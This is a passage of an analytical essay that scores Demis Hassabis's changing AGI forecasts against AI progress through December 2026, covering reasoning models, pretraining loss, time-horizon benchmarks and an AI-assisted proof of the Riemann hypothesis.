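Hassabis's forecasts are best compared where he gave a range. He gave Kantrowitz one in January 2025 and another in January 2026, and the second started three years later and ended six years later than the first. Some of this shift may be due to the physical skills he mentioned only in the second interview. Between January and October 2026 the range moved earlier, its start by more than two years and its end by more than six. By October, Hassabis himself was saying that his forecast had moved.

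Hassabis's claim to have been consistent since 2010 fits these forecasts quite well if he means only that he has always expected AGI around 2030. Every estimate he has given since January 2025 includes part of that year or comes within three months of it. But 2030 has moved from the late end of his range to the early end, then to the middle, and it now falls just after the range. Someone making plans would have heard very different advice from him in January 2026 and in October of that year.

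Even if Hassabis's date had never moved, it would be weaker evidence than it seems. He said at Stanford that, with a magic wand, he would have had AGI built in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it would then have arrived perhaps ten years later. That would put AGI around 2040. Instead, chatbots started a commercial race that he neither planned nor wanted, and if the 2010 schedule holds, that race will be part of the reason.

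The need for breakthroughs makes the shorter dates less plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that the necessary breakthroughs come at random, once every three years on average. The chance of none in t years is e^(−t/3). Over five years, the chance of at least one is 81% and the chance of at least two is 50%. Over three years, the chances fall to 63% and 26%. So the "very good chance" Hassabis gave in April is reasonable if AGI needs one breakthrough and doubtful if it needs two, and his October range is hard to believe if it needs two. The shorter dates would be easier to believe if some lab already had one of the breakthroughs and hadn't published it. Hassabis would be in a position to know that, but outsiders wouldn't.

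### Does the high bar protect him?

Hassabis's definition of AGI is so demanding that it can look like a way of never being wrong. Whatever models achieve, he can point to something that some person can do and the models can't.

His strict definition of AGI makes some of his claims safer, such as the claim that nobody has built AGI yet, but it makes his dates riskier. Suppose that by October 2029 models can do most office work but still can't invent a conjecture that mathematicians care about. Someone who had forecast AGI for that date and defined it as the ability to do most office work would be right, but Hassabis would be wrong unless he then switched to a looser term. He has used several, including "AGI-like systems" and the "very capable, very general systems" that he expected "in the next few years", according to Fortune (2023). Anyone scoring his forecasts should use the definition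 he gave with each date.

He has also passed up chances to loosen his definition of AGI. When Kantrowitz mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished everyone could agree that AGI had already gone by, Hassabis answered that AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He hasn't made his definition much stricter either. In August 2024, well before his estimates got short, he already required a system that could invent Go or the Riemann hypothesis. The one clear addition is physical skill, which "everything the human brain can do" arguably already covered.

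Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do all this would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have come up with new theories, and he reserved the word for things no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately, but nobody has ever been Einstein, Picasso and an elite athlete at once, so a single system that was all three would be far more capable than any person who has lived. Because his standard for AGI is so high, other people could reasonably announce it years before he does.

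No finite set of tests can show that a system has all human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has proposed one specific test, which he calls the Einstein Test: train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A pass would be impressive, but it would show invention in only one field and wouldn't establish whether the system was consistent. The test would also be hard to run. Developers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data, and far less text survives from before 1911 than large models now train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data.

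## The forecast set against AI progress to December 2026

In September 2024, about seven months after the *Hard Fork* interview, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Other laboratories soon built their own reasoning models. These are the best test so far of Hassabis's view that large models needed planning and search as well as scale.

### Reasoning models and the planning he wanted

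To make a reasoning model, a laboratory gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to split a problem into parts, check its steps and drop an approach that isn't working. It also learns to write for longer when a problem is hard, which uses more computation at the time of answering.

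The gains were large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Their pretraining loss was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

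The timing suggests that the new method mattered more than a general growth in computing power. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI researchers post) points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. We would expect this if each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents that help write its code.

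OpenAI now offers the extra computation as a setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), "max" gives the model more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach, while "ultra" has four agents work in parallel. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 88.8% alone and 91.9% with ultra on a test of command-line work.

Exploring alternatives and choosing among them is close to what Hassabis meant by planning, but the mechanism differs from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's search is a separate program that records which moves it has tried and can work out exactly where each one leads. A reasoning model writes a stream of text and changes approach by writing another sentence. Nothing outside the model records which options it has explored, and it can't reliably determine where a step will lead unless it can run a program or a proof checker. Parallel agents come closer to a tree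 search, but four agents are far fewer than the thousands of positions AlphaZero examines each second.

Hassabis was therefore right that large models lacked planning, but less right about how laboratories would add it. He expected to put a planner on top of a large model, but training instead produced much of the planning inside the model. This was not clearly the Nobel-worthy innovation he had in mind, since reinforcement learning was decades old and DeepMind had built its reputation on it. Like AlphaZero, reasoning models learn best where success is easy to score. The three measures on which progress sped up in Epoch AI's analysis mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the gains may be smaller in other areas.

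### Whether pretraining hit a wall

Laboratories rarely publish their pretraining loss, so for most of this period outsiders could only guess whether it was still falling. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety limits.

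Two days later the research group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing among had been shrinking by about 2% a year and was now shrinking by about 14%. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months after February than it had from GPT-3.5 to February.

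*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took the record as confirmation that there was no wall. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published a loss curve for the company's models, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Someone looking at OpenAI's record a year earlier might well have concluded the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning. That supports Hassabis's view that more than one kind of improvement was necessary, but it isn't evidence that scaling had hit a limit, because OpenAI may not have been scaling much. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026),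 argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then within a few months fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used a backlog of computing power. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect a loss measured per token. The sample was also all code, so a company that added more code to its training data would probably see this loss fall even if its models hadn't improved at predicting other text.

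Even if the acceleration is real, the record isn't enough to tell whether scale or invention caused it. Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute makes each year's drop in loss smaller than the last, so a sevenfold speed-up must have come from something else, which could be a burst of compute, better methods, better data or all of these. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, scale would explain the improvement, but if they fell below it, OpenAI must have found ways to get more from the same compute.

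That plot would help but wouldn't fully separate the two, because the value of an invention can depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. The design seems to have contributed a factor of 1.1 if a laboratory adopts it before scaling up, but a factor of 4 if the laboratory scales up first, even though the finished model is the same.

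Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much data and model design had each contributed by training small models on every combination of yearly data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of only 3.7. But they warn against concluding that design mattered little, because much of the design work went into keeping large training runs from breaking down, and without it there would have been less scaling.

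Hassabis's refusal to predict a wall looks sensible. His belief that scale alone would not produce AGI remains untested, because nobody has scaled a 2024 model with no new ideas to see whether it stalls. His warning that loss may not translate into ability has held up better. The Swedish site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reported that broad capability indexes stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss broke from its own. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

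### Current systems against his criteria

The case for AGI is strongest on breadth. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a little over 50% on a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields and 62.6% on a test of operating ordinary computer software. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what its systems can do now. The tests don't cover the physical skills that Hassabis added to his definition in January.

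It is harder to argue that AI has become consistent. The same model solved 83% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics, and scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but it is a good example of what Hassabis calls jagged intelligence. Reliability has improved enough to change how people use AI. In the interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an OpenAI researcher said it had crossed the threshold where the tools start to feel useful in practice. Hassabis's standard is much higher, since he wants even experts to struggle to find a mistake.

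The usual measure of long-term planning is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

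A 50% success rate is low for long-term planning. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing each day-long task in a five-day project and can't recover from a failure. If the failures are independent, it will finish the project about 3% of the time. To finish nine times out of ten, it would need to succeed at about 98% of the daily tasks. Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so the real odds are better than this, but a long time horizon at 50% success is still some way from dependable planning.

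Continual learning has the least public evidence of progress. Models can consult far more text than in 2024. In OpenAI's test of retrieval from long inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% at 512,000 to a million. But as with the Kalamang grammar, looking something up is different from having learned it, so a model could score 100% on this test and still be no better at a job after a year of doing it.

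### Proving a conjecture and posing one

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Hassabis's favorite example of invention. Alpöge said he had discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's model (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

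Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. A month before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis.

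But Hassabis's test was coming up with the Riemann hypothesis, which is a different kind of task from proving it. Claude and Alpöge started from a precise statement that generations of mathematicians had already judged important, and they could use Lean to check whether they had succeeded. In 1859 Riemann had to pick one statement out of endless possible ones. He had no proof of it and no program that could score its importance.

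The proof might still contain another kind of invention. According to Williams, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If Claude created either, Hassabis would have to take it seriously. Nobody can tell yet, because Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that mathematicians give more credit for explaining why an idea is a natural one to have, which is closer to the skill Hassabis has in mind.

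Computers have posed conjectures, but none of comparable importance. The Ramanujan Machine, which Gal Raayoni and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, searches for formulas that match constants such as π to many decimal places. Mathematicians have proved some of its formulas, but a numerical match doesn't show that a formula is important. In the same year DeepMind researchers, including Hassabis, trained neural networks to find patterns in data about knots. The networks showed which properties were related, and human mathematicians turned the relationship into a conjecture and proved it. Mathematicians may also take decades to recognize that a conjecture is important, so a system could pass Hassabis's test well before anyone knew.

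### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Hassabis's latest dates, between October 2028 and October 2029, are easier to believe if AI is already speeding up AI research. The evidence from his own company is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

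Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over from Hassabis in August, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts can be true. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, AI could be doing a great deal of work just to keep progress steady. The 88% figure doesn't settle the question, because a change that needs a minute of human attention counts the same as one that needs a week.

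OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. Its internal use of AI agents grew about 22-fold in the six months before July 2026, but the company said that adoption doesn't measure research progress. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A faster pace would matter for Hassabis's dates, because if breakthroughs came every 18 months on average instead of every three years, the chance of at least two within three years would rise from 26% to 59%.

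### Scoring the forecast

By some people's standards, the forecast has already come true. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that he thought it was AGI. He suggested that readers ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. That is a reasonable test of breadth, but it doesn't test continual learning or original invention. AGI has not arrived by Hassabis's definition. It is harder to say whether "AGI-like systems", the looser phrase he used in February 2024, have arrived, because current models have much of the planning ability he said was missing then.

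The table uses his strict definition and three possible meanings of "wouldn't be surprised". He gave no probability, so these readings are only illustrations. The last two columns assume that the chance of AGI arriving, if it hasn't already, is the same every year.

| Probability of AGI by February 2034 | Brier score if it arrives | Brier score if it doesn't | Chance of arrival by December 2026 | Chance by February 2034, given none so far |
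|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 6% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 18% | 39% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 36% | 69% |

On the middle reading, there was an 82% chance that AGI would not have arrived by now, so its absence is only weak evidence against him. Someone who initially thought the 20% and 80% forecasts equally likely, and considered nothing else, would now put about 40% on the higher one. That is probably too low, because Hassabis's remarks in early 2024 suggest that he didn't expect AGI within two or three years, which would put more of his probability late in the decade than a constant yearly chance does. None of the date ranges he has given since then has begun. The earliest, which he gave in January 2025, starts in January 2028.
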